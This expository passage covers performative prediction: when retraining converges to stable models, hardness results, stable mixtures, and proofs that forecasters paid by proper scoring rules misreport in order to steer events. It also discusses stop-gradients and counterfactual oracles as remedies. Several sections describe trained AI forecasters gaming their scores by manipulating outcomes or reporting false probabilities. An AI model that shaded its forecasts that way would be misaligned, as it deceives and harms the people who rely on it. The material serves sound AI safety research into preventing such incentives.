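- The *strong convexity* γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards. A large γ means a steep-sided bowl with a well-defined bottom.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if G(θ) is the model that retraining produces after θ, then

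‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖.

If the ratio ρ = εβ/γ is below 1, Banach's theorem applies, and retraining converges to a single stable model from any start. The inequality follows in three steps:

1. Replacing θ′ with θ moves the data by at most ε‖θ − θ′‖.
2. At the model G(θ′), the average gradient on the old data is zero, because G(θ′) was the best model for them. On the new data, the gradient there is therefore at most βε‖θ − θ′‖. (If G(θ′) lies on the edge of the permitted range, a similar argument works.)
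3. In a bowl with curvature of at least γ, the gradient grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the bottom. The new best model is therefore at most βε‖θ − θ′‖/γ away from G(θ′).

For squared error, β and γ are equal, so ρ is the sensitivity. In the coin-tossing example, where the forecast shifts the chances with strength 0.2, repeated retraining moves the announced chance of heads from 70% to 74%, then 74.8%, then 74.96%, approaching the stable 75%.

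The ratio ρ describes the worst case, so repeated correction can converge even when ρ is above 1. The bank-run map is steepest near 53%, where its slope is 1.245, so ρ is above 1 and the theorem does not apply. Repeated correction still converges from every starting point, although not always to the same forecast. In a simulation by Perdomo and colleagues using data on 18,357 people, applicants for credit adjusted three of their ten recorded features to look less likely to default. Retraining by small gradient steps diverged when applicants could adjust these features a lot, but it converged when they could adjust them only a little, even though none of the sensitivities tested met the theorem's condition for that method.

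### What breaks without each assumption

Perdomo and colleagues also show that none of the assumptions can simply be dropped. For each one, they construct a case in which the others hold and retraining fails:

- Without strong convexity, even a tiny reaction can cause endless jumps. Suppose θ must lie between −1 and 1, the loss is yθ, and the outcome y is εθ. Whenever θ is positive, the best reply is −1, and whenever it is negative, the best reply is 1. Retraining alternates between the two for every positive ε and never reaches the stable model at 0.
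- Without smoothness, a kink in the loss can have the same effect. In their example, retraining alternates between 2 and −1/(2ε).
- If the ratio is 1 or more, retraining can run away. Suppose the outcome is 1 + εθ and the loss is squared error. With ε = 1, the outcome is always one more than the forecast, so no stable model exists. With ε = 2, a stable model exists at −1, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on.
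- If the data jump at a threshold, there may be nothing to converge to. Suppose the outcome is 0 when the forecast is at least one half and 1 when it is lower. Retraining then alternates between 0 and 1.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model exists at any finite sensitivity, provided that the loss is continuous and convex and the parameters stay within a closed, bounded and convex set. When ρ exceeds 1, a stable model may therefore exist without being unique or easy to reach.

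### When only part of the data reacts

Some of the data usually have nothing to do with the model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the distribution in round t as

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ,

where Pₜ is a distribution that the model cannot influence and αₜ is its share. Only the remaining share reacts, so the contraction factor falls from ρ to (1 − αₜ)ρ. If at least 40% of the data are independent of the model in every round, retraining can tolerate a ratio of 1.5, because 0.6 × 1.5 is 0.9.

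The same mixing can remove fixed points. Suppose the chance of a run is 0.8f(p) + 0.2c, where c is a fixed risk that has nothing to do with the newspaper. The slope is then at most 0.8 × 1.245 = 0.996, so there is only one fixed point instead of three. It lies at about 17% if c is 30%, and at 90% if c is 90%. The newspaper can now find the correct forecast by researching the bank, which could not help it choose among three correct forecasts before.

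The independent part may change over time and move the stable model with it. Lee and Zrnic compare retraining with using the current stable model in every round. They show that the total extra loss from retraining is at most a constant times the initial error plus the total distance the stable model moves. Retraining can therefore follow slow drift, but the guarantee becomes weak when the independent part changes quickly.

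### Why stable models are hard to find beyond the threshold

Retraining can fail at ρ = 1 even though a better method would work. If the outcome is always −θ, retraining from any θ other than 0 alternates between θ and −θ, while moving only halfway to the retrained model reaches the stable model, θ = 0, in one step. It was therefore unclear whether retraining or the problem itself caused the failures beyond the threshold.

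Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding even an approximately stable model is *PPAD-complete* just above ρ = 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, and solving one is like looking for a room with no way out in a maze of one-way corridors. Each room has at most one way in and one way out, and you start in a room with no way in. If you keep walking, you must eventually reach a room with no way out, because you can never return to a room you have already visited. But the maze may have exponentially many rooms, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and they include finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, which is a set of strategies that no player gains by changing alone.

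Their proof uses the small steps that cured the overshooting forecasts. Take any map T whose fixed points are hard to find, and let the data react according to

g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x).

The maps g and T have the same fixed points. If λ is small, g(x) is close to x, so the sensitivity of g is barely above 1. But x − g(x) is only λ times x − T(x), so an approximate answer must be more precise to be useful. Hard cases close to the threshold are therefore hard only when a precise answer is required. With a permitted error of 0.001, on the scale that Anagnostides and colleagues use, hard cases begin at a ratio of about 1.07.

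These hard cases arise even with squared error and a linear reaction. If the parameters could take any value, finding the stable model would mean solving a system of linear equations, which a computer can do quickly. In the hard cases, each parameter must stay within fixed bounds, and any combination of parameters may be at their bounds in the stable model.

The PPAD result would no longer imply that the problem is hard if someone found a fast algorithm for the whole class. Anagnostides and colleagues also give a lower bound that would still hold. If a learner can discover the reaction only by proposing a model and seeing what retraining returns, the number of attempts it needs can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, however fast its computer is. With one parameter, the learner can halve an interval by checking whether the forecast was too high or too low, but with many parameters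 a single answer no longer rules out half of the possibilities.

They describe a method that is efficient for ρ up to and including 1. It tracks a region that must contain the stable model and shrinks that region after each test. This helps just below the threshold, where plain retraining is slow. To reduce the error a thousandfold, retraining needs about 10 rounds if each round halves the error, but almost 700 if each round removes only 1%.

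### Mixing several models

A learner can avoid these obstacles by choosing at random among several models. In a *stable mixture*, no single model does better on the data that the mixture produces. Formally, a mixture μ is stable with error δ if

E[ℓ(z; θ)] ≤ min over θ′ of E[ℓ(z; θ′)] + δ.

On both sides, the average is over models θ drawn from μ and data z drawn from D(θ), so the alternative θ′ is tested on data that other models produced.

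Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, show without assuming anything about how people react that many familiar training methods produce such mixtures. Their argument uses *regret*, the difference between a learner's total loss over T rounds and that of the best single model in hindsight. A *no-regret* algorithm is one whose regret grows more slowly than T, even against an opponent who chooses each loss after seeing the learner's model.

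In performative prediction, the public acts as the opponent. Each round, the learner deploys θₜ and observes a data point from D(θₜ). After T rounds, it picks one of its T models uniformly at random. The learner's average loss is then the left side of the stability condition, apart from sampling noise that averages out, and the loss of the best model in hindsight is the right side. The mixture is therefore stable in expectation, with an error of at most the regret divided by T. The proof doesn't require comparing D(θ) at two nearby models, so D need not be continuous.

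In the threshold example, retraining on only the latest outcome makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1. If the learner retrains on its whole history instead, each forecast is the average of all past outcomes. After an initial forecast of 0, the forecasts are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. They approach 1/2, while the outcomes keep alternating between 0 and 1.

Juan Perdomo's earlier work on calibration without continuity led to stable mixtures for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error. The newer theorem also covers models that change people's features, and any loss for which a no-regret algorithm exists. If the loss is convex, ordinary gradient descent is one such algorithm. Previous proofs for gradient descent required strong convexity and a ratio below 1.

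The theorem extends to several learners whose models affect the same people, such as competing navigation apps. Earlier theory required the square root of the sum of the learners' squared ratios to stay below 1. Ten apps with a ratio of 0.32 each would fail that test, although each would pass easily alone. Farina and Perdomo show, without this condition, that if every learner uses a no-regret algorithm, a random draw from their shared history is stable for all of them.

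Mixtures have limits too. Under some reactions, a mixture's error can be made arbitrarily small but never zero. If the loss is not convex, even an approximately stable mixture may not exist. Mixing can also disadvantage the people concerned. Two pupils with identical school records may receive predictions from different models, and if these fall on opposite sides of a cutoff, only one pupil gets extra help.

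### How many deployments it takes

A social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) therefore counts deployments instead of data points. For a convex loss, the no-regret guarantee for gradient descent requires a number of deployments proportional to 1/δ², where δ is the permitted error. The paper's new method needs about d log(1/δ) deployments, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, where d is the number of parameters. Reducing δ from 1% to 0.01% multiplies the first number by 10,000 but only roughly doubles the second.

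The method works in two phases:

1. The learner deploys a model from the middle of the region it is still searching. It measures the average gradient of the loss on the resulting data, treating the distribution as fixed, as a stop-gradient would. It then discards the part of the region in which the gradient points to a higher loss, and repeats the process with a model from what remains.
2. Once the region is small enough, the learner stops deploying models. It uses the recorded gradients to calculate how often the mixture should use each model it has tried.

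With one parameter, this resembles the halving search for a fixed point. If the reaction jumps, the search closes in on the jump, and the mixture combines models from both sides of it.

No method can do much better when high accuracy is required. For errors up to a constant divided by d, Farina and Perdomo prove that any algorithm, even a randomised one, sometimes needs a number of deployments proportional to the smaller of 1/δ² and d log(1/δ). They construct a problem in which deploying a model reveals only the value and gradient of a hidden convex function at that point. An approximate minimum of the function can be computed from any stable mixture, so known limits on finding such minima also apply to deployments.

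If ρ is at most 1, the learner doesn't need to keep randomising. It can average the parameters of the models in the mixture, and the resulting single model is stable with an error of at most

δ + ((εβ − γ)/2) × V,

where V measures how widely the models are spread and is never negative. When εβ ≤ γ, the second term cannot increase the error. This result needs a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture, which the new method can supply if it collects enough data in each deployment. It holds even at ρ = 1, where retraining may alternate forever.

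Averaging can fail when the reaction jumps. In the lockdown example, the forecaster mixed announcements of 50% and 50.1%. Announcing their average, 50.05%, triggers a lockdown, which makes the true probability 25%.

### Stable but harmful, or far from optimal

A stable model can keep a harmful situation going. Suppose a borrower has a 10% chance of default at a low interest rate and a 30% chance at a high one, and the lender charges the high rate if the predicted risk is above 20%. Predictions of 10% and 30% are then both stable. If the lender starts with 30%, the new data will keep matching that prediction, and retraining will never show that the same borrower would have been safer at the lower rate. Stability does not determine which of several correct forecasts a forecaster ought to choose.

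Stability does not guarantee accuracy either. In the threshold example, the learner that retrains on its whole history ends up with a squared error of about 0.25, since its forecasts are near one half and the outcome is always 0 or 1.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one if the loss is γ-strongly convex and changes at a rate of at most L as the data change. This bound is small when people react weakly to the model (small ε), but it can be too large to be useful when they react more strongly, even if retraining still converges.

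Take an event with probability f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. The slope is 0.8, so repeated correction converges to the only fixed point, 50%, from every start. The expected squared error of a forecast p is

0.25 − 0.6(p − 0.5)²,

which is largest at exactly 50%. The stable forecast therefore has the highest expected error of all. The distance limit is 1.6 here, more than the whole range of possible forecasts. If the forecaster announces 0%, the true probability is 10% and the expected squared error is only 0.1. Announcing 100% works equally well, although both forecasts are ten percentage points off and the stable one is exactly right.

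## What does a forecaster paid for accuracy report?

In a 1956 paper on scoring rules, John McCarthy assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying her could influence the event. Boeken and colleagues point out that most work on scoring rules makes the same assumption. If the forecast can affect the event, a forecaster who takes this into account when maximising her expected score will usually announce a number she knows to be wrong.

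### Accuracy and predictability

Gneiting and Raftery showed that every proper scoring rule has the same basic form. For a yes-or-no event, the expected payment for announcing p when the true probability is q is

S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p).

G(p) is the expected payment for an honest forecast of p. It is convex, which means it curves upwards, and g(p) is its slope. For the quadratic rule, G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p) and g(p) = 2p − 1. This G is lowest at 50%, where the outcome is hardest to predict.

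The slope g(p) is also the forecaster's stake in the outcome. Setting q to 1 and then to 0 shows that g(p) equals her payment if the event happens minus her payment if it doesn't. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who has announced 90% receives 0.99 if the event happens and 0.19 if it doesn't, so her stake is 0.8.

With q = f(p), the expected payment is G(p) + g(p)(f(p) − p). By the product rule, its slope in p is

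g(p) + g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)(f′(p) − 1) = g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p).

The term g′(p)(f(p) − p) rewards accuracy. Since g′(p) is positive under a strictly proper rule with a smoothly curving G, this term pushes the forecast up when it is too low and down when it is too high. The term f′(p)g(p) is the gain from changing the event's probability, and it equals the forecaster's influence on the event, f′(p), times her stake in it, g(p).

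At a fixed point, the accuracy term is zero, but the term for her influence on the event usually isn't. If the forecaster moves her report slightly away from the fixed point, her loss from inaccuracy grows with the square of the move, while her gain from influencing the event grows in proportion to it, so the gain is larger when the move is small enough.

### Two worked examples

Suppose the true probability is f(p) = 0.21 + 0.3p. The slope is 0.3 and the only fixed point is 30%. Under the quadratic rule, the slope of the expected payment is

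2(0.21 − 0.7p) + 0.3(2p − 1) = 0.12 − 0.8p,

which is zero at p = 0.15. The forecaster therefore announces 15%, and the true probability is then 25.5%.

| | Announcing 30% | Announcing 15% |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 30% | 25.5% |
| Loss from uncertainty, f(p)(1 − f(p)) | 0.210 | 0.190 |
| Loss from inaccuracy, (p − f(p))² | 0 | 0.011 |
| Expected payment | 0.790 | 0.799 |

She halves her forecast to raise her expected payment by about 1%. The logarithmic rule distorts the forecast less in this case. Under that rule, she would announce about 20.5%, and the true probability would be 27.2%.

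In the bank-run example, honest forecasts of 10% and 90% each pay 0.91 under the quadratic rule, and an honest forecast of 60% pays 0.76. Forecasting a certain run makes the true chance 94.6% and pays the most, 0.946. Oesterheld and colleagues use a version of the quadratic rule that doubles each payment and subtracts 1, so forecasting a certain run scores about 0.89 on their scale and the honest forecasts of 10% and 90% score 0.82.

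The forecaster could also exaggerate in the other direction, where the best forecast is about 3%. This makes the true chance of a run 8.2% and pays 0.922. Honest forecasts at the two ends pay the same, but exaggeration is more effective at the top, where it removes almost half of the remaining chance that the bank survives. The forecaster therefore gains most by frightening the depositors, even though the scoring rule does not consider whether a run is good or bad.

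Under the logarithmic rule, the forecaster would announce about 97.3%, and the true chance of a run would be 93.7%. Announcing 100% would be too risky, because the payment is minus infinity if the run doesn't happen.

People who want a forecast to steer events can choose the direction. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* mentions loss functions that directly reward a particular outcome. Under a proper scoring rule, the direction is instead whichever one makes the forecaster's payment largest.

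### Why honest forecasts are almost never the best paid

A cleverer choice of proper scoring rule cannot guarantee honesty. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper rule and any probability p* strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction map whose only fixed point is p* but under which another forecast pays more. The proof has three steps:

1. Imagine a world in which every forecast comes true, so that f(p) = p. Because G is strictly convex, some other forecast p′ pays more than p*.
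2. Now let the true probability be pulled slightly towards p*, so that f(p) = (1 − α)p + αp* for some small positive α. The only fixed point is now p*.
3. If α is small enough, p′ is still almost correct and still pays more than p*.

The slope of f in this proof is less than 1, so repeatedly correcting the forecast would converge to p*. The forecaster can therefore easily find the only honest answer, but her payment still gives her an incentive to report a different one.

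They also show that such worlds are typical. Suppose the reaction map is drawn at random from a distribution over smooth maps in which no particular combination of value and slope has a positive probability. Then, with probability 1, no forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is both a fixed point and the best-paid report. This follows from the derivative, because an honest forecast in that range can be the best paid only by coincidence, when f′(p) is exactly zero there or the fixed point lies exactly at the minimum of G, which is 50% under the quadratic rule.

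The theorem does not cover forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%. For example, if announcing 100% makes the event certain, that forecast is honest and also earns the highest possible payment under the quadratic rule. The theorem also does not specify the size of the error. If a forecast has almost no influence, the report that earns the most may differ from the truth by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

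### How large the error can be

Setting the slope of the expected payment to zero gives the error of the best-paid forecast:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p).

The error is large if the forecast strongly influences the outcome, if the forecaster has a large stake in the outcome, or if the penalty for small inaccuracies is weak. Under the quadratic rule, g(p)/g′(p) = p − 1/2, so the error is the slope of f times the distance of the forecast from 50%. In the linear example, this is 0.3 × 0.35, or 10.5 percentage points. The error is at most half the largest slope under the quadratic rule, and at most about 0.22 times the largest slope under the logarithmic rule. If the best-paid forecast is 0% or 100%, the formula gives an upper limit on the error instead of its exact size.

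Oesterheld and colleagues extend this to any number of outcomes:

‖p − f(p)‖ ≤ ‖Df(p)‖ × ‖g(p)‖ / γ.

Here ‖Df(p)‖ is the largest factor by which f magnifies a small change in the forecast, ‖g(p)‖ is the steepness of G, and γ is a lower limit on how strongly G curves at p. If f never magnifies a change by more than a factor L < 1, the forecast's distance from the single fixed point is at most the error divided by 1 − L.

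This second limit becomes useless as L approaches 1. In one of their examples, the true probability is f(p) = 0.024 + 0.97p for forecasts up to 80% and stays at 80% for higher forecasts. The only fixed point is 80%, and announcing it scores 0.84 under the quadratic rule. Announcing 0% gets the highest score, 0.976, because the true probability is then only 2.4%. The forecaster has turned a likely event into a very unlikely one, but checking her forecasts against outcomes would reveal an error of only 2.4 percentage points.

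To see how large errors might typically be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated forecasters paid by the quadratic rule. With two outcomes and a linear reaction map whose slope was at most 0.5, the error could be as large as the theory allows. For example, with a slope of 0.3 and a fixed point of about 21%, the forecaster announces 0% and the true probability is 15%. At slopes above 0.5, the largest possible error falls because the forecast can't go below 0% or above 100%, and the true probability follows the forecast more closely.

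For five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear maps of the form f(p) = Ap. Each column of the matrix A was a probability distribution, drawn uniformly from all possible distributions. They stopped 52 runs that took longer than 120 seconds, leaving 948.

| Distance of the best-paid forecast | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the true distribution it produces | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
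| From the fixed point | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

These are straight-line distances between lists of five probabilities. A forecaster who wrongly moves seven percentage points from one outcome to another is about 0.1 away from the truth.

Most errors were far below the theoretical limit based only on the strength of the influence, by 0.404 on average across all errors. A limit that also uses the forecast's distance from an even spread over the five outcomes was much closer, with an average gap of 0.064, but it can be calculated only once the forecast is known. The location of the fixed point also predicted the error better than the strength of the influence did (correlations of 0.41 and 0.31). Where one outcome is already likely, the forecaster has a larger stake in it.

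Large errors are common among the random linear maps in the simulations, but real audiences may react differently. A linear map has the same slope everywhere, so it cannot represent a threshold, or a public that ignores small changes in a forecast and panics at large ones. It also has only one fixed point, apart from special cases. The random matrices were not modelled on an actual audience, so the averages are not estimates of how dishonest a real forecaster would be. If a published forecast moves the true probability by only 0.02 for each unit of change, the quadratic rule leads to an error of at most one percentage point. The simulated forecasters also knew f exactly, whereas a real forecaster would have to learn how her audience reacts.

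### Scoring rules that shrink the error

Since the error depends on g(p)/g′(p), one remedy is to choose a rule that makes this ratio small everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues do this for two outcomes with an exponential rule:

G(p) = e^(Kp)/K and g(p) = e^(Kp).

The derivative of g is K times g, so the ratio is 1/K at every forecast. If the slope of f never exceeds L in absolute value, the error is at most L/K, so increasing K can make it as small as desired. In the linear example, where the slope is 0.3, setting K = 30 reduces the error from 10.5 percentage points to one. The forecaster announces 31.4%, and the true probability is 30.4%.

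Her forecast is now slightly too high instead of too low, because this rule always pays her more if the event happens. The rule therefore does not make her indifferent between several fixed points. In the bank-run example, a large K would move her forecast close to the honest 90%, but she would still gain by causing the run.

The drawback of this accuracy is that the stakes vary enormously. Under the exponential rule, the loss from overstating the true probability q by a given amount is proportional to e^(Kq). With K = 30, the loss from the same mistake is about 26 billion times as large at 90% as at 10%. A mistake that costs a human expert one cent at 10% would cost her about $265 million at 90%. An AI system trained on such a rule might learn to forecast well when the true probability is high and badly everywhere else.

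No other proper rule avoids this problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a rule keeps the error below ε for every reaction map with slopes up to L, the ratio between its largest and smallest penalties for the same misreport must grow exponentially in 1/ε, even if forecasts near 0% and 100% are excluded. For example, with slopes of up to 1 and true probabilities between 25% and 75%, a forecaster might overstate the truth by twice the permitted error. By their formula, the largest penalty for doing so must be at least seven times the smallest if the permitted error is one percentage point, and more than 10²⁰ times the smallest if it is a tenth of a point.

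Perdomo and colleagues could bring stable and optimal models closer together by adding a penalty that increases the curvature of the loss. Oesterheld and colleagues reject this approach for scoring rules because the penalised rule would no longer be proper, so the forecaster would misreport even when her forecast had no influence.

With three or more outcomes, every positive L has some level of accuracy that no proper scoring rule can guarantee, however high the stakes. This is because a forecast of two outcomes can only be too high or too low, but the possible forecasts of three outcomes form a triangle, where a forecaster can also err along a contour line of G, on which the payment for honesty stays the same.

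Such a sideways error greatly reduces the forecaster's expected payment only if the direction of steepest ascent changes quickly along the contour. A contour that passes around the middle of the triangle cannot bend sharply everywhere, so every rule has a stretch where the forecaster loses little from a sideways error compared with what it would gain from moving uphill. The proof constructs a world where a sideways error shifts the true distribution uphill, toward higher expected payment, so the forecaster gains by making the error.

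The error that the proof shows to be unavoidable is small, about 1.3% of L when L is close to zero. The theorem therefore rules out arbitrarily accurate forecasts, but some rules may still be accurate enough for some purposes.

### Misreporting in conditional forecasts

Ordinary scoring rules can fail even when the forecaster cannot influence the probabilities she is asked to report. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm in which a decision maker chooses whichever action is forecast to be more likely to succeed. The first action succeeds 50% of the time and the second 25% of the time. If the forecaster reports both probabilities honestly, the decision maker takes the first action, and the expected quadratic payment is 0.75.

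If the forecaster instead reports 20% for the first action and 25% for the second, the decision maker takes the second. The forecaster's expected payment rises to about 0.81, because the second action's outcome is easier to predict. The 25% forecast is correct, and the false 20% forecast is never tested because the decision maker doesn't take the first action. The forecaster has therefore halved the chance of success while keeping a perfect observed record.

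Boeken and colleagues then show that even the tested forecast may be wrong. Suppose a decision maker chooses an action with an unpredictable outcome whenever the forecasts are nearly correct, and one with a predictable outcome otherwise. An honest forecaster who has to predict a 50% event receives 0.75. If she instead announces 10% for an action with a 5% chance of success, and the decision maker switches to that action, she receives 0.95. They prove that if nothing is known about how the decision maker chooses, an ordinary scoring rule cannot rule out such misreporting if it can pay more for a slightly wrong forecast of an easy event than for a perfect forecast of a hard one.

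This result complements that of Oesterheld and colleagues, who allow the forecast to change the probability being forecast. In these examples, the forecast changes only which probability gets tested.

### A fixed salary with audits

Alan Chan had studied the problem for yes-or-no events before either of these papers, and proposed paying forecasters differently. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, starts from the probability p that the event would have if the forecast had no effect. The forecaster announces r, which changes the probability in one of two ways:

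- In the *drift* model, the probability moves towards the forecast and becomes αr + (1 − α)p. A forecast of high inflation, for example, may lead people to buy goods early and push prices up.
- In the *reversion* model, a confident forecast moves the probability towards 50%. If a candidate seems certain to win, some of her supporters may stay at home.

Chan also lets the person paying the forecaster audit her. The chance that an audit exposes a misreport grows with the distance between r and p, and a forecaster who fails the audit pays a cost c. But however large c is, announcing p is not the best policy under any strictly proper rule unless p is 0%, 50% or 100%. The expected audit cost is at its minimum at r = p, so it is flat there, whereas the gain from influencing the event is not. A tiny misreport in the right direction therefore gains the forecaster more than it adds to her expected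 audit cost.

For the drift model and the quadratic rule, Chan calculates the best-paid forecast exactly. If an audit exposes a misreport with probability (r − p)², it is

r = p + α(2p − 1)/(2c + 2 − 4α),

limited to the range from 0% to 100%, provided that the denominator is positive. With p and α both equal to 0.3, this is the linear example from above. Without audits, the forecaster announces 15%. With c = 1, she announces 25.7%, and with c = 10, 29.4%. Higher costs bring her closer to 30%, but no finite cost brings her all the way.

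In numerical tests of the quadratic, logarithmic and spherical rules (the last is another standard proper rule), forecasters exaggerated in the drift model and were too cautious in the reversion model. No rule always kept reports closest to p. Under reversion, reports were closer to p with the quadratic and spherical rules than with the logarithmic rule, but under drift the ranking depended on p. Someone choosing between these rules would need to know how the public reacts.

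Chan counts any forecast other than p as manipulation, a different standard from the fixed point. In the drift model the two standards agree, since announcing p leaves the probability at p. In the reversion model they usually don't. If p is 80%, announcing 80% lowers the true probability to 69.2%, and the fixed point is 73.4%. Without audits, a forecaster paid by the quadratic rule announces 68.1%, which makes the true probability 76.0%. Her forecast is 11.9 points below 80%, of which 6.6 would be needed to make the forecast come true and the other 5.3 are a distortion caused by the payment.

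Under the rules Chan proposes, the forecaster receives the same positive amount, like a salary, whatever she forecasts and whatever happens. Only the audits give her an incentive to be honest. She no longer has a stake in the event, so she gains nothing by influencing it. Her expected payment is the salary minus the expected audit cost, and that cost is smallest when she announces p.

This works only if the audit can detect departures from p, the probability in a world without the forecast. Nobody observes that world, so an inaccurate forecast may look just as plausible as the true one. Documents might show that a bank's economists believed something other than what they published, but Chan notes that it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm. The model also assumes that the forecaster already knows p, so it does not show that a salary and audits would motivate her to do the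 research needed to find it.

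## Which scoring and training methods remove the incentive to steer?

Chan's fixed salary removes the forecaster's stake in the event, but also her reward for working out how likely it is. Other researchers have tried to keep the reward for accuracy and remove only the gain from influencing events. That means keeping the accuracy term, g′(p)(f(p) − p), in the slope of the expected payment and removing the influence term, f′(p)g(p).

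### Stop-gradients

A stop-gradient removes the influence term during training. Treutlein and Hudson explain its effect with a two-player game, in which the players could be two parts of one AI system. A forecaster chooses p and receives S(p, q). A modeller chooses q, its estimate of the true probability, and receives −½(f(p) − q)², which is highest when q = f(p). Each player takes the other's choice as given.

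In an equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its choice alone. If the scoring rule is strictly proper, the equilibria are exactly the fixed points of f:

- In any equilibrium, q = f(p), because the modeller could otherwise do better, and p = q, because the scoring rule is strictly proper. Together these give f(p) = p.
- If f(p) = p and the modeller chooses q = p, the modeller has its highest possible payoff, zero, and the forecaster is already reporting q. Neither can gain by changing.

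If the forecaster instead moved first and knew that the modeller would respond, it would maximise S(p, f(p)) and again have a reason to steer.

Developers can get the same effect without setting up a game or knowing f, because ordinary gradient training treats each outcome as given. If Y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the quadratic rule adjusts p in proportion to Y − p, which averages f(p) − p. For the map f(p) = 0.21 + 0.3p, the average adjustment is zero at the fixed point of 30%, so training stays there apart from random noise.

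Policy-gradient training, a common form of reinforcement learning, tries different forecasts and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Near 30%, the system might try 29% and 31%. Each differs by 0.7 percentage points from the true probability it produces, but 29% scores 0.7912 on average and 31% scores 0.7888, because the lower forecast makes the event rarer and so easier to predict. Training therefore pushes the forecast down towards 15%, which has the highest average score. Q-learning, which estimates the average score of every possible forecast and picks the one with the highest, also ends up at 15%.

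Treutlein and Hudson show that stop-gradient training behaves like correcting a forecast in small steps. It converges to a nearby fixed point if the slope of f at that point is below 1, as it is at the 10% and 90% fixed points in the bank-run example.

Regret can also be used to analyze learners that never settle on one forecast. In each round, the learner forecasts p and is compared with an expert who knows the resulting true probability f(p), but not the outcome. Both are scored on the outcomes that the learner's forecasts produced. Under the quadratic rule, the learner's expected regret in a round is (p − f(p))². If f and the expected scores are continuous and the scores have bounded variance, average regret goes to zero if and only if the average error does. This result depends on scoring the expert on the learner's outcomes. If the expert were instead scored on the outcomes that its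 own forecasts would have caused, a learner could match it only by finding the forecast with the highest expected score.

A prediction market can achieve something similar without a stop-gradient, by leaving each trader with little influence. In Treutlein and Hudson's model, trader i holds a share wᵢ of the capital and announces pᵢ. The market forecast p̂ is the weighted average, and the event's probability is f(p̂). In equilibrium,

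|pᵢ − f(p̂)| ≤ wᵢ × |f′(p̂) g(pᵢ)/g′(pᵢ)|.

This is the single forecaster's error formula multiplied by the trader's share. In the linear example, a single forecaster announces 15%, ten equal traders announce 29.1%, and a hundred announce 29.9%. The model assumes that all traders know f and none has private information. One large trader can make the market's average wrong, even though the small traders will still forecast accurately.

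The main objection to stop-gradients is that a forecaster with no incentive to steer can still cause harm. A newspaper whose forecast settles at 90% has helped frighten the bank's customers, even though nothing rewarded it for that. Treutlein and Hudson accept this, and say that the safest oracles would predict only what they cannot influence. They still prefer a stop-gradient to ordinary score maximisation, because a system trained with one reports what it believes and does not select the fixed point with the best score.

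A trained system may also regain the incentive to steer. Hudson (2025) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a model trained only on historical data could never influence those data. Training therefore gives no evidence about what the model will do once its forecasts can affect outcomes, and a model that has learnt to search for high-scoring forecasts may start to exploit its influence. Developers can also bring the incentive back by choosing between trained systems by score.

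### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a *counterfactual oracle*, which is scored only on forecasts that nobody reads and that therefore cannot influence anyone. After the system has answered, a random process occasionally causes an *erasure*, in which nobody ever sees the answer and an automatic program waits for the outcome, then scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. In all other cases, the operators shut the system down with a reward of zero and only then read the answer, so they can still use its forecasts.

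The system is scored only if its answer is erased before anyone reads it, and its reward is otherwise zero, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. Its expected reward is the probability of an erasure multiplied by the expected score given an erasure. An erased answer cannot affect the outcome, so the system faces an ordinary forecasting problem. Its best answer is the true probability of the outcome if nobody reads the answer.

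The guarantee requires a scoring program that the system cannot manipulate, and questions whose answers will become known even if the forecast is erased. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, doctors must test the treatment even if nobody has seen the forecast. The operators must also not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle would anticipate this, and its answer would describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's forecast.

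Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the predictions, the companies earn 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If people read them, each company earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of its predicted profit. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions went unread, but not when people read them. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, a perfectly trained network predicts 6, and the actual profit rises to 7.8 if people read that prediction. Only a prediction of 10.5 would come true after people read it.

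Heitzig objects that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world for anyone who has read it. In the traffic example, the oracle would announce a 90% chance of a jam, and the announcement would cut the chance to 18%. A driver who believed the announcement would greatly overestimate the risk of a jam.

But some readers do want to know what would happen if nobody read the prediction. A road authority deciding whether to warn drivers needs to know what will happen without a warning, and 90% is the right answer to that question. In a related approach called *counterfactual planning*, a system chooses its actions inside a model world that deliberately differs from the real one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want the predictions to be self-defeating. Heitzig's objection is therefore decisive for questions about what will happen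 after publication, but weak when the predictions are used as warnings. The 2021 paper also describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model world. The operators then never have to discard a real answer, but the answers are only as good as the model's representation of a world without them.

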